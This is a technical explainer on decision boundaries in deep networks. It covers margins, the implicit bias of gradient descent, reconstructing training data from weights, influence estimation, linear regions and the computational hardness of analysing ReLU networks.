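# Decision boundaries in deep networks: why they are hard to inspect, and whether training data can make them match the true ones

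## What is a decision boundary, and what would make one true?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the input as a row of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries. A deep network is a classifier that computes its answer in many layers. Each layer performs a simple operation on the previous layer's output, and the numbers that determine these operations are the network's weights.

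### Logits, ties and margins

The last layer gives each label a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The network outputs the label with the highest score. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs x where f_i(x) = f_j(x), with f_i(x) being the logit of label i on input x. Comparing probabilities instead of logits gives the same boundary, because softmax preserves ties and order. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) explains this step and applies the same definition to large language models.

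With ten labels there are 45 pairs, and two logits can easily tie at an input where a third label beats both. Such ties aren't on the decision boundary, so *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) requires the two tied labels to have the highest probability of all. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines the boundary between labels i and j as the inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted label from one to the other. The two definitions give the same surface except in unusual cases, such as where two logits touch at a point without crossing.

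A small example shows all of this at work. Suppose an input consists of only two numbers, u and v, and a linear classifier computes two logits:

- cat: 3u + 5v − 10
- dog: v

Subtracting the second logit from the first gives 3u + 4v − 10. The classifier answers "cat" where this difference is positive and "dog" where it is negative. The boundary is where the difference is zero, which is a straight line through the points (2, 1) and (−2, 4). At the input (3, 4), the logits are 19 and 4, so "cat" leads by 15. This lead is the input's margin in score. Its margin in input distance is the shortest distance to the line, which is the lead divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), or 15/5 = 3.

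The score margin can change while the distance to the boundary stays the same. Doubling every number in the two formulas raises the score margin to 30 and pushes the probability of "cat" closer to 1, but the line doesn't move and the distance is still 3. Paiton and colleagues write that a classifying network "can be described entirely in terms of its category decision boundaries", which is true of its labels but not of its confidence. Panahi and colleagues start from the observation that two classifiers with the same boundary can stretch nearby inputs in very different ways.

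Adding a third label, "fox", whose logit is always 3, removes part of the boundary between cat and dog. Along the old line the cat and dog logits both equal v, so the model predicts fox wherever v is below 3. The point (2, 1) is therefore no longer on the cat-dog boundary, since both labels score only 1 there, but (−2, 4) still is, since both score 4.

### How a hidden layer bends the line

A hidden layer is a set of units between the input and the logits. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a number z and outputs max(0, z), so positive values pass through unchanged and negative values become zero. Suppose we leave out the fox class and two hidden units compute p = max(0, u) and q = max(0, v). The logits use the same formulas as before, with p and q in place of u and v, so their difference is 3p + 4q − 10.

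Where u and v are both positive, the boundary is unchanged. Where u is negative, p stays at zero, the difference becomes 4v − 10, and the boundary is the horizontal line v = 2.5. Where v is negative, the boundary is the vertical line u = 10/3. The single straight line has become three straight pieces with corners at (0, 2.5) and (10/3, 0). This changes the label of some inputs. For example, the linear classifier labeled (−6, 6) a dog by 4 points, but the network labels it a cat by 14.

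Each of the four quadrants in this example is a linear region, a part of input space on which the network acts as one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Every ReLU network is continuous and piecewise affine (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020, *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*), so its scores can have corners but no jumps. The same paper proves that if a generic network has only one hidden layer, with one more unit than the input has dimensions, then a decision region has at most one bounded piece. With two inputs and three hidden units, for example, such a network can have one bounded "cat" area surrounded by "dog", but not two. In deeper networks, the folds of later layers are bent when traced back to the input, which is why *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses the term "bent hyperplane".

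### Training, test error and altered inputs

Training sets the weights of a real network. It usually starts from random weights and measures a loss on labelled examples. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In the two-label example, the loss is 0.69 for an input on the boundary and about 0.0000003 for a cat at (3, 4). Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then shifts the boundary by moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

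Test error is the share of held-out labelled examples that a network misclassifies. It can be tiny even when the boundary has the wrong shape, because it is an average over only the inputs that were sampled. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which the two classes were points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. They used a network whose boundary had to be an ellipsoid and trained it on a million points. It then made no errors on 10 million samples, even though most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length.

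Test examples come from the support of the data distribution, the part of input space where it can produce examples. Researchers often describe the support as a data manifold, or as containing one, meaning a low-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs seem to lie. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the manifold's dimension for each class of CIFAR-10. Counting the main directions in which the images vary gave about 10, and comparing distances between nearest neighbours gave about 20. Both estimates are under one per cent of the 3,072 dimensions of the input space. Almost every direction therefore leads off the manifold, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out that a boundary can classify points on the manifold well and still be wrong about points right next to it.

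An adversarial example is an input chosen because the classifier gets it wrong, usually a slightly changed copy of one it gets right. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, which Salvatore and colleagues follow, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook by Petersen and Zech, adds the condition that the correct label must stay the same. Without it, repainting a panda as a wombat would count as an attack. Lecture slides from the Interactive Audio Lab, *DL adversarial examples*, compare an attack, which changes the input, with training, in which gradient descent changes the boundary. In the linear example, moving the cat at (3, 4) slightly more than 3 units straight towards the line is enough to change how it is classified.

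Some researchers use the term more widely. Daniel Ziegler, who led a team at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described one such project to Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team built a classifier to catch sentences that introduce an injury into a story, and asked contractors to write injuries it would miss. The contractors could write any text they liked, with no original input to stay close to, and any injury the classifier missed counted as a failure.

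### Three boundaries that could be the true one

To call a boundary wrong is to compare it with another one, and there are at least three candidates.

The Bayes boundary is the boundary of the classifier with the lowest possible error under the true data distribution. For two classes, it is the set of inputs for which each label has probability 1/2. Even this classifier usually makes some errors, because identical inputs can have different labels. For example, of two patients with the same record, one may die and the other recover. Panahi and colleagues consider two equally common classes that scatter in the same bell-shaped way around two centres. The Bayes boundary then runs midway between the centres, at right angles to the line joining them. If the centres are 4 units apart and the standard deviation is 1, about 2.3% of inputs fall on the wrong side, which is the lowest possible error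 rate. If one class becomes nine times as common as the other, but the inputs within each class are distributed as before, the boundary moves about 0.55 units towards the rarer class.

The human boundary is the one implied by how people would label inputs. Petersen and Zech model it as a fixed "ground-truth classifier". They distinguish it from the Bayes classifier because it has an extra label for irrelevant inputs, such as pure noise, and because it covers inputs outside the support, which people can often label well. Treating it as fixed is a simplification. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images along the decision boundaries of networks and showed them to 246 people in 116,715 trials. The participants varied considerably in what they saw, so people's boundaries differ around such images, and a network can hardly match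 them all.

The intended boundary is the one the designers want, including on inputs that people would misjudge.

The three agree on most inputs, so the difference is easy to overlook. The Bayes and human boundaries differ on a photograph of a panda with faint computed noise added. A person still sees a panda, but the altered picture is not a photograph, so it lies outside the support of the data distribution, and a classifier can call it a wombat and still have the lowest possible error. The same thing happens in two dimensions, in a variation on an example from *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Let all the data lie on the line v = 0, with u between −1 and 1, and let the correct label be the sign of u. A classifier that uses the sign of 0.1u + v has a tilted boundary but makes no mistakes on this data. Yet it changes its answer when (0.5, 0) moves to (0.5, −0.06), although u stays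 the same.

The Bayes boundary can differ from the intended one, as it did for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models, which consisted of readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The boundary here is a cut-off on the risk of death, so the Bayes boundary for the recorded outcomes can put a patient on the outpatient side because of the asthma. The designers wanted the opposite, since asthmatics without hospital care are at much higher risk. More records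 of the same kind would not have corrected this. Caruana later told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the purpose. That is a sweeping estimate, but medical treatment commonly hides the danger it treats.

The human and intended boundaries differ where people are poor judges. Filan gives the example of Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and rewarding it for decisions that raise long-run profit, when the people giving the rewards cannot be sure which decisions those are. If every director would approve a merger that will lose money, the human label is "good" and the intended label is "bad". The Bayes boundary depends on where the labels came from. It reproduces the directors' error if the labels are their verdicts, but it may not if the labels are profits recorded ten years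 later.

### Three claims

The case for distrusting the boundaries of deep networks rests on three claims:

1. Training examples shape the boundary.
2. The network's nonlinear structure hides it, so that nobody can check it by inspection.
3. One should therefore expect errors in natural parts of input space, on unaltered inputs that the data distribution could have produced, as well as on inputs that an attacker has changed.

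The "therefore" is the weak step, because a boundary that nobody can inspect may still be in the right place. The third claim follows only if the training examples also leave the boundary's position undetermined, or put it in the wrong place, in a region where ordinary inputs fall.

Researchers on the pneumonia project had to decide this question in practice. On one of their datasets, the neural network was far better than logistic regression, a simple linear method, at ranking patients by risk (0.86 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The researchers knew about the asthma problem from the readable rules, and they knew ways to repair it in the network. They still decided not to use the network because they couldn't find out what else it had learned that might need repair.

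## How do training examples shape the boundary a network learns?

Every training example contributes to how gradient descent moves the boundary, but some contribute far more than others. By the end of training, a few examples may determine where the boundary lies, while the rest could move a long way without affecting it. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier with four training examples.

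### Four points and a line

Suppose the positive examples are (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the negative ones are (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Of the many lines that separate them, the maximum-margin line is the one farthest from its nearest example. Here it is the vertical line x₁ = 1, which is 1 unit from both (2, 0) and (0, 0). Moving (3, 1) to (30, 1) does not change the line, but moving (2, 0) to (1.5, 0) shifts it to x₁ = 0.75. The examples that determine the line, here (2, 0) and (0, 0), are called its support vectors.

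The cross-entropy loss contains no term for distance to the boundary, yet gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin line. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for every dataset that a linear classifier can separate. The weights grow without limit, because larger weights always lower the loss a little more, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction.

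An example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score margin grows. Suppose a model scores four training examples with s(x₁ − 1), which puts the boundary in the right place, at x₁ = 1, for any positive s. The two examples nearest the boundary have a score margin of s, and the other two have a margin of 2s. At s = 10, the loss gradient weights each near example about 22,000 times as heavily as each far one. This ratio keeps rising with s, so eventually the near examples alone determine the boundary.

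Training approaches this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the error in direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. They also treat the constant term in the score as one more weight to keep small, which can make the limit differ slightly from the textbook maximum-margin line. In the four-point example, the two are the same.

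### From lines to networks

A network with two labels computes a score Φ(θ; x) from its weights θ and an input x, and the sign of the score gives the label. For example, the score could be the difference between the cat and dog logits. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies the score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases (constant terms) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Doubling every weight in such a network with three layers multiplies its scores by 8 but doesn't change their signs, so the labels depend only on the direction of θ.

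Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, took the smallest score margin in the training set and divided it by the length of θ raised to the power L. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the right side, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of θ converges instead of wandering for ever. If we rescale the limit so that the smallest score margin is 1, it satisfies

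θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) > 1.

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, written as +1 or −1, and ∇_θ Φ(θ; xᵢ) lists how fast the score on that example changes with each weight. The trained weights are thus a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples, and only those with the smallest score margin contribute.

The four-point classifier is a case with L = 1. Its weights are (1, 0, −1), counting the constant term, and the gradient at an input is simply (x₁, x₂, 1). The condition becomes

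(1, 0, −1) = ½ · (2, 0, 1) − 3/2 · (0, 0, 1).

The other two examples have λ = 0 and drop out.

In a linear classifier, this condition is enough to identify the maximum-margin solution. In a deep network, it is only a stationarity condition (a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT condition), meaning that no small change to the weights increases the margin to first order. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct networks where training ends at such a point with less than the largest possible margin. Several different boundaries can therefore satisfy the condition on the same data, and the starting weights can determine which one the network learns. An example with λ = 0 may also have influenced the result by steering early training towards one of these solutions rather than another.

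The margin in these theorems is a score margin relative to the size of the weights. It sets a lower limit on the distance from a training example to the boundary, but the limit can be very loose if the score changes steeply with the input. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether this bias also makes classifiers fragile.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes a homogeneous network, a perfect fit to the training data, unlimited training time and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li also cover finite steps, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU. Real networks usually have biases, and many have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Engineers train them in finite steps on small random batches, often with the optimiser AdamW, which rescales the step for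 each weight separately. Many stop long before the network fits every example.

Some of the theory seems to hold despite these departures. Ji and Telgarsky trained a DenseNet, an image classifier with both biases and skip connections, and its normalised margins still stabilised. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the stationarity result to non-homogeneous networks that meet two technical assumptions. Soudry and colleagues had warned that changing the optimiser changes the bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two popular alternatives to gradient descent, using a definition of the margin that allows other measures of weight size, which can favour different boundaries.

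The assumption of unlimited training time is harder to justify. Lyu and Li trained a small network without biases on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it classified all the training images correctly by epoch 38 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between then and epoch 10,000, the normalised margin grew about 21-fold while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. To train for that long, they had to raise the learning rate (the size of the training steps) as the loss fell, and rework the arithmetic because the loss reached about 10⁻⁸⁸², too small for standard number formats. Training normally stops far short of this, so networks in ordinary use tend towards the stationarity condition without reaching it.

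### Running the equation backwards

Even as an approximation, the condition ties the weights to particular training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used it to recover the examples from the weights. They trained a three-layer network to tell animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Then they took 1,000 images of random noise, gave each a multiplier λ, and adjusted the images and multipliers until the weighted sum of gradients came as close as possible to the trained network's weights. They assumed nothing about the images except the range of the pixel values.

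Many candidates stayed noise, but dozens turned into slightly grainy copies of training images. The method may work because the network's weights supply more equations than there are unknowns. It has about 4.1 million weights, each supplying one equation, while the 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on or near the margin. The method also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer, but it was harder to apply to larger training sets and to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Haim and colleagues picked out the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images, which someone without those images could not do.

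They pointed out that the solution might not be unique, and it usually isn't. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that one can split a training example into two, or merge two into one, and the condition will still hold. In the four-point classifier, for example, we can replace (2, 0), which has multiplier ½, with (2, 5) and (2, −5), each with multiplier ¼. The two new contributions add up to the old one, both new points lie exactly on the margin, and the boundary is still x₁ = 1, even with 5,000 in place of 5.

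The same trick works in a ReLU network as long as the new points stay in the old point's linear region and keep its label. For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues proved that if the training data leave some direction of input space unused, there are alternative training sets at any distance from the real one, with every point on the margin. Unused directions are common. In MNIST, for example, most of each image is black background.

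Their experiments support this. On 500 artificial examples, reconstructions that started from different distances satisfied the condition about equally well (the misfit was between 330 and 332 every time) but differed greatly in how close they came to the real data. When the researchers shifted all the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images by a constant that the attack did not take into account, the reconstructions were only vague likenesses after a small shift and unrecognisable after a large one.

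Longer training can make reconstruction easier or harder, depending on what the attacker knows. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, whereas Refael and colleagues conclude that such networks leak less. Longer training brings a network closer to the limit, so it satisfies the equation more exactly. This helps an attacker who already knows roughly where the true solution lies, but it also allows the false solutions to be further from the true one.

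The training data cannot be inferred from the boundary alone. Many settings of the weights produce the same boundary, so the boundary contains less information than the weights, and even the weights are consistent with many training sets. An auditor who finds a set of examples that accounts exactly for a network's weights therefore can't conclude that the network learned from them. Recovering a recognisable photograph is much better evidence, but its strength comes from what the auditor already knows about photographs.

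### Moving the examples and measuring the response

Changing the training examples and retraining the network shows their effect more directly. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) and measured the distance to the boundary in chosen directions. They used DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and moves the input to that classifier's boundary. DeepFool finds a short path across the network's real boundary, but not always the shortest, so the distances it gives can be larger than the true ones.

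One experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 were noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction. The shortest routes found to the boundary through the other 99 directions had a median length of 12.4. The boundary therefore lay mainly across the informative direction.

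Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so researchers tested the effect of removing information by filtering the fine detail out of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a boundary far from the images in the fine-detail directions, yet it lost only about 3% accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the originals classified just 27% of the filtered images correctly, because its boundary was close to the images in those directions and filtering moved many of them across it. Training this second network on filtered images for a few more epochs was enough to move that boundary away. A network can therefore lose part of its boundary when the examples that support it are removed from training.

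Swapping the coarse and fine patterns in every training image also largely swapped the directions in which the boundary was near and far, both on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This is good evidence that the data, and not just the network's architecture, determine where the boundary is close.

In another experiment, shifting the training examples by a few tenths of a unit gave the trained network an entirely different boundary. The artificial dataset had two features, either of which could separate the classes perfectly. Along the first, positive examples lay at +ε and negative ones at −ε. Along the second, the classes alternated every 10 units. When ε was below 0.2, the network learned a striped boundary with almost no dependence on the first feature. When ε was above 0.5, it learned a single flat boundary across the first feature. Test accuracy was 100% in both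 cases.

This result also shows that training does not always maximise the distance between the examples and the boundary. The striped boundary could have stayed 5 units from every example, but training produced the flat one, which came within about half a unit of some. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let a straight path join examples of the same class. A related preference for simple functions, covered in a later section, matters most away from the data.

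A few examples can also reshape a boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy and picked 100 training images at random. They moved each image just across the boundary, kept its original label and trained the network a little more. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions they had been shifted. It changed much less near 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. The shifted images played a role similar to that of support vectors, but the examples that support a deep network's boundary need not be the closest ones to it, so they are hard to identify.

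### Does training push the boundary away from the examples?

The decision boundary can move closer to the training examples as training continues, although the maximum-margin theorems suggest it should move away. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the average distance from 1,000 images to the boundary over 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The distance rose sharply in the first epoch and then fell, even as the test error improved. The pattern was similar for training and test images. Adding adversarial examples to the training data slowed the fall considerably.

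The average distance to the boundary falls partly because the loss is highest on misclassified images, so gradient descent moves the boundary towards them. When the boundary passes one of these images, the image counts as correct but lies very close to the boundary, which lowers the average. Mickisch and colleagues say this cannot account for the whole decline, and they offer no complete explanation.

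Lyu and Li, however, found that longer training on MNIST increased the distance to the boundary for both training and test images. They followed networks for thousands of epochs after every training image was classified correctly, whereas Mickisch and colleagues mostly watched a network that was still correcting its errors. This difference probably explains much of the conflict, but not all of it, since Mickisch and colleagues also saw a small decline in distance on MNIST after the error had nearly vanished. Their evidence is also weaker, because they report the same pattern for CIFAR-10 without showing the results, and DeepFool can overestimate distances by different amounts at different stages of training. The safest reading is that the theorem describes very late training and offers little evidence about the period in which engineers usually stop.

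### Tracing one prediction to its examples

If examples shape the boundary, one might hope to explain a surprising prediction by finding the examples behind it. The obvious method is to remove an example, train again and see what changes, but doing this for every example is far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

I(i, test) = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i with respect to the weights, and g_test is the same gradient for the test input. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights. The formula gives the rate at which the test loss changes as example i gains weight in training. Removing example i from a training set of n examples changes the test loss by roughly −I/n.

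The estimate is a straight-line approximation, so it can be inaccurate when one example makes up a large share of the training data. Suppose a model's only weight is trained to equal the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. For a test value of 4, the estimate is that removing the 6 will raise the loss by 1, but retraining without it raises the loss by about 2.6. With thousands of examples, this particular error is usually small.

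A worse problem with deep networks is that the formula assumes the trained weights sit at a single minimum of the loss and shift smoothly when the data change. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, explain that a small change in the data can instead lead training to a different minimum, which no calculation around the old weights can predict. They studied TRAK, a method that sidesteps this problem by treating the network as linear around its trained weights. They calculated the share of pairs of training examples whose order of influence was guaranteed not to reverse after a small change in the data. For a CIFAR-10 network, this share was 0% with ordinary distances and 68.7% when they measured changes in the data relative to how much the network's internal features vary.

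The 0% means that none of the rankings could be proved safe from reversal, not that all of them were wrong. The higher figure depends on accepting the chosen measure of change. The same analysis was more useful for finding bad labels. Checking the fifth of the training examples with the most influence on their own predictions found 94.1% of the labels that Li and colleagues had corrupted.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of a training example's influence with the results of actual retraining. The methods it tests follow the example's effect through the recorded steps of training, so they don't need to assume that the loss has a single valley. Deng and colleagues left an example out of one training step, repeated all the later steps and measured the change in the test loss. Most such methods use formulas for plain gradient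 descent even for networks trained with AdamW, so they also derived a formula for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Network, trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
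| GPT-2, a small language model | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, a small language model | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The right formula helps in every case, but at the highest learning rate even its ranking is close to random. Errors grow with the size of the training steps and the number of steps that follow the example, so the estimates are most reliable for examples seen near the end of training. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. These estimates tracked the true errors well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89), so an investigator can at least learn which attributions to distrust.

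Even a perfect ranking of training examples by their individual influence could miss a group of examples that causes an error. In the pneumonia data, the misleading link between asthma and survival came from many patients' records. Removing any one record would hardly have moved the boundary, although together they put it in the wrong place.

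## Why can't the boundary be read off the weights?

Tracing a boundary back to its training examples gives only estimates, but the weights of a trained network are exact. Anyone with a copy of the network can work out the label of any one input, because each step is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison with zero. Finding the whole boundary, which is every input where two labels tie, is much harder because its position depends on all the layers jointly.

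### One flat piece per region

The small ReLU network in the first section has four linear regions and a boundary made of three straight pieces. Larger ReLU networks have the same kind of structure. Inputs that switch the same units on (positive output) and off (zero output) share a linear region. Within a region, setting two logits equal gives a linear equation whose solutions form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The boundary follows this hyperplane to the edge of the region and continues along a different one on the other side.

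Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, turned this into an exact formula. Take a network with two labels and two hidden layers, and choose an on/off pattern. In each hidden layer's weight matrix, replace the rows of the units that are off with zeros, and call the results A₁ and A₂. If w is the last layer's weight vector, the score in that region is α·x + β, where

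α = (A₂A₁)ᵀ w

and β collects the constant terms. The boundary consists of the solutions of α·x + β = 0 that lie inside the region, for every pattern in turn.

In the first section's network, where the score is 3p + 4q − 10, α is (3, 4) where both units are on, (0, 4) where only q is on, and (3, 0) where only p is on. Each of these vectors corresponds to one of the boundary's three straight pieces. Where both units are off, the score is always −10, so there is no boundary there. At each corner, the boundary bends by the angle between the neighbouring α vectors, which is about 37 degrees at (0, 2.5) and 53 degrees at (10/3, 0).

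With more layers, each entry of α is a sum of products of weights, one from each layer, so the effect of a single weight depends on all the others. Changing one unit also alters several regions at once. In the small network, for example, raising the 4 to a 5 moves two of the three pieces.

Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can quickly check whether any input produces a given pattern and, if so, whether the boundary passes through the region where it does. But there are too many patterns to check one by one. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most never occur for any input, but finding the whole boundary requires working out which ones do.

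The formula for one image also does not apply to the next. Balestriero and colleagues checked which images shared a region in standard networks and never found two images in the same region, before or after training.

### Folding

In the space of the last hidden layer's outputs, the boundary between two labels is a flat hyperplane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how this boundary, when traced back to the input, folds each time it crosses a hyperplane belonging to an earlier layer. In one example, the boundary of a five-layer network that tells Egyptian cats from tabbies is a hyperplane folded extensively by the four earlier layers. Formulas for the fold angles exist, but they become unwieldy beyond two layers.

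A network with a single input shows how quickly folds multiply. Let each layer compute the tent map

g(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½),

where relu(z) means max(0, z) and x is between 0 and 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. The layer thus folds the interval in two, so that 0.3 and 0.7, for example, both land on 0.6. Suppose the network answers "cat" when the final output is above ½. With one layer, the boundary consists of two points, ¼ and ¾. With two layers, the final output is ½ when the first layer's output is ¼ or ¾, which happens at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Each further layer doubles the number of points, so L layers give 2ᴸ.

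Ten layers of two units each therefore produce 1,024 boundary points, spaced 1/1024 apart. With the same twenty units in one hidden layer, the output can bend in only twenty places, so it has at most 21 linear pieces, each of which can cross ½ only once. A single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to match the deep network.

Nothing in the deep network's weights shows that its boundary has 1,024 points. Every layer contains the same three numbers (2, −4 and ½), and the effect of changing them depends on the layer. Multiplying the first layer's output by 0.49 leaves 502 boundary points, but doing the same to the last layer's output leaves none, because the output then never reaches ½.

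### Trained networks fold far less than they could

The tent-map network is built by hand, and training rarely seems to produce anything like it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a limit on the average number of regions in a network with random weights. Per unit volume of input space, it is at most

(T × number of units)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of input dimensions and T is a constant that depends on the network's slopes and biases. Depth does not appear in the formula, although the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

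The theorem doesn't guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on MNIST digits and, as training progressed, counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The theory predicted about 96 regions, one per unit, and the count stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value throughout. Giving some of the digits random labels, which should favour a more complicated function, raised the count only slightly. They also trained networks of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608, and training again increased the count only by a small factor.

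A unit creates many regions only if its input crosses its on/off threshold many times. This requires either very steep slopes or precisely coordinated slopes and thresholds. The tent-map network has both, since its output changes 1,024 times as fast as its input and every fold falls exactly in the middle. Random starting weights have neither, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty finding either.

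This makes trained networks much simpler than the worst case, but still too complex to read. The counts come from lines and planes through the input space, and the bound grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions the 32 units of the first hidden layer alone produce 2³² regions, about 4.3 billion, if their hyperplanes are in general position (as randomly chosen ones are). The experiments also used small, fully connected networks. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional networks but had not worked out the details.

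### What the hardness theorems prove

Complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that an algorithm could avoid going through the regions one by one. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody knows a quick method that solves every case of any of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.

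Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One such property is that the network correctly classifies every input in a given set. If it misclassifies one, running the network on that input confirms the error, but it is hard to find such an input or prove that none exists.

Counting regions is also hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. One network with six hidden units has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. The table gives their results for the four definitions that depend only on the function a network computes. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete one. In coNP, a "no" answer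 is quick to check, whereas in NP a "yes" is.

| Question about ReLU networks | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there more than one linear region? | Quick to decide | NP-hard |
| How many linear regions are there? | #P-hard | Hard even to approximate |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | Quick to decide | coNP-complete |

The proof works by turning logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "not a, and (a or b)", where a and b can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The only solution is a = 0, b = 1. The corresponding network computes

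relu(T(a, b) + 0.4 − relu(a) − relu(1 − a − b)).

The term T, also made of ReLU units, is zero at the four corners where a and b are each 0 or 1, and negative everywhere else. At a corner, relu(a) equals 1 if "not a" is false, and relu(1 − a − b) equals 1 if "a or b" is false. The output is therefore 0.4 at the solution, falls to zero a short distance away, and is zero at the other three corners.

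With the classifier's threshold at 0.2, the boundary is a small loop around the solution. A formula with no solution would give a network with no boundary. For a formula with 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ corners. A quick way to tell whether any such network has a boundary would also quickly solve every logical puzzle of this kind.

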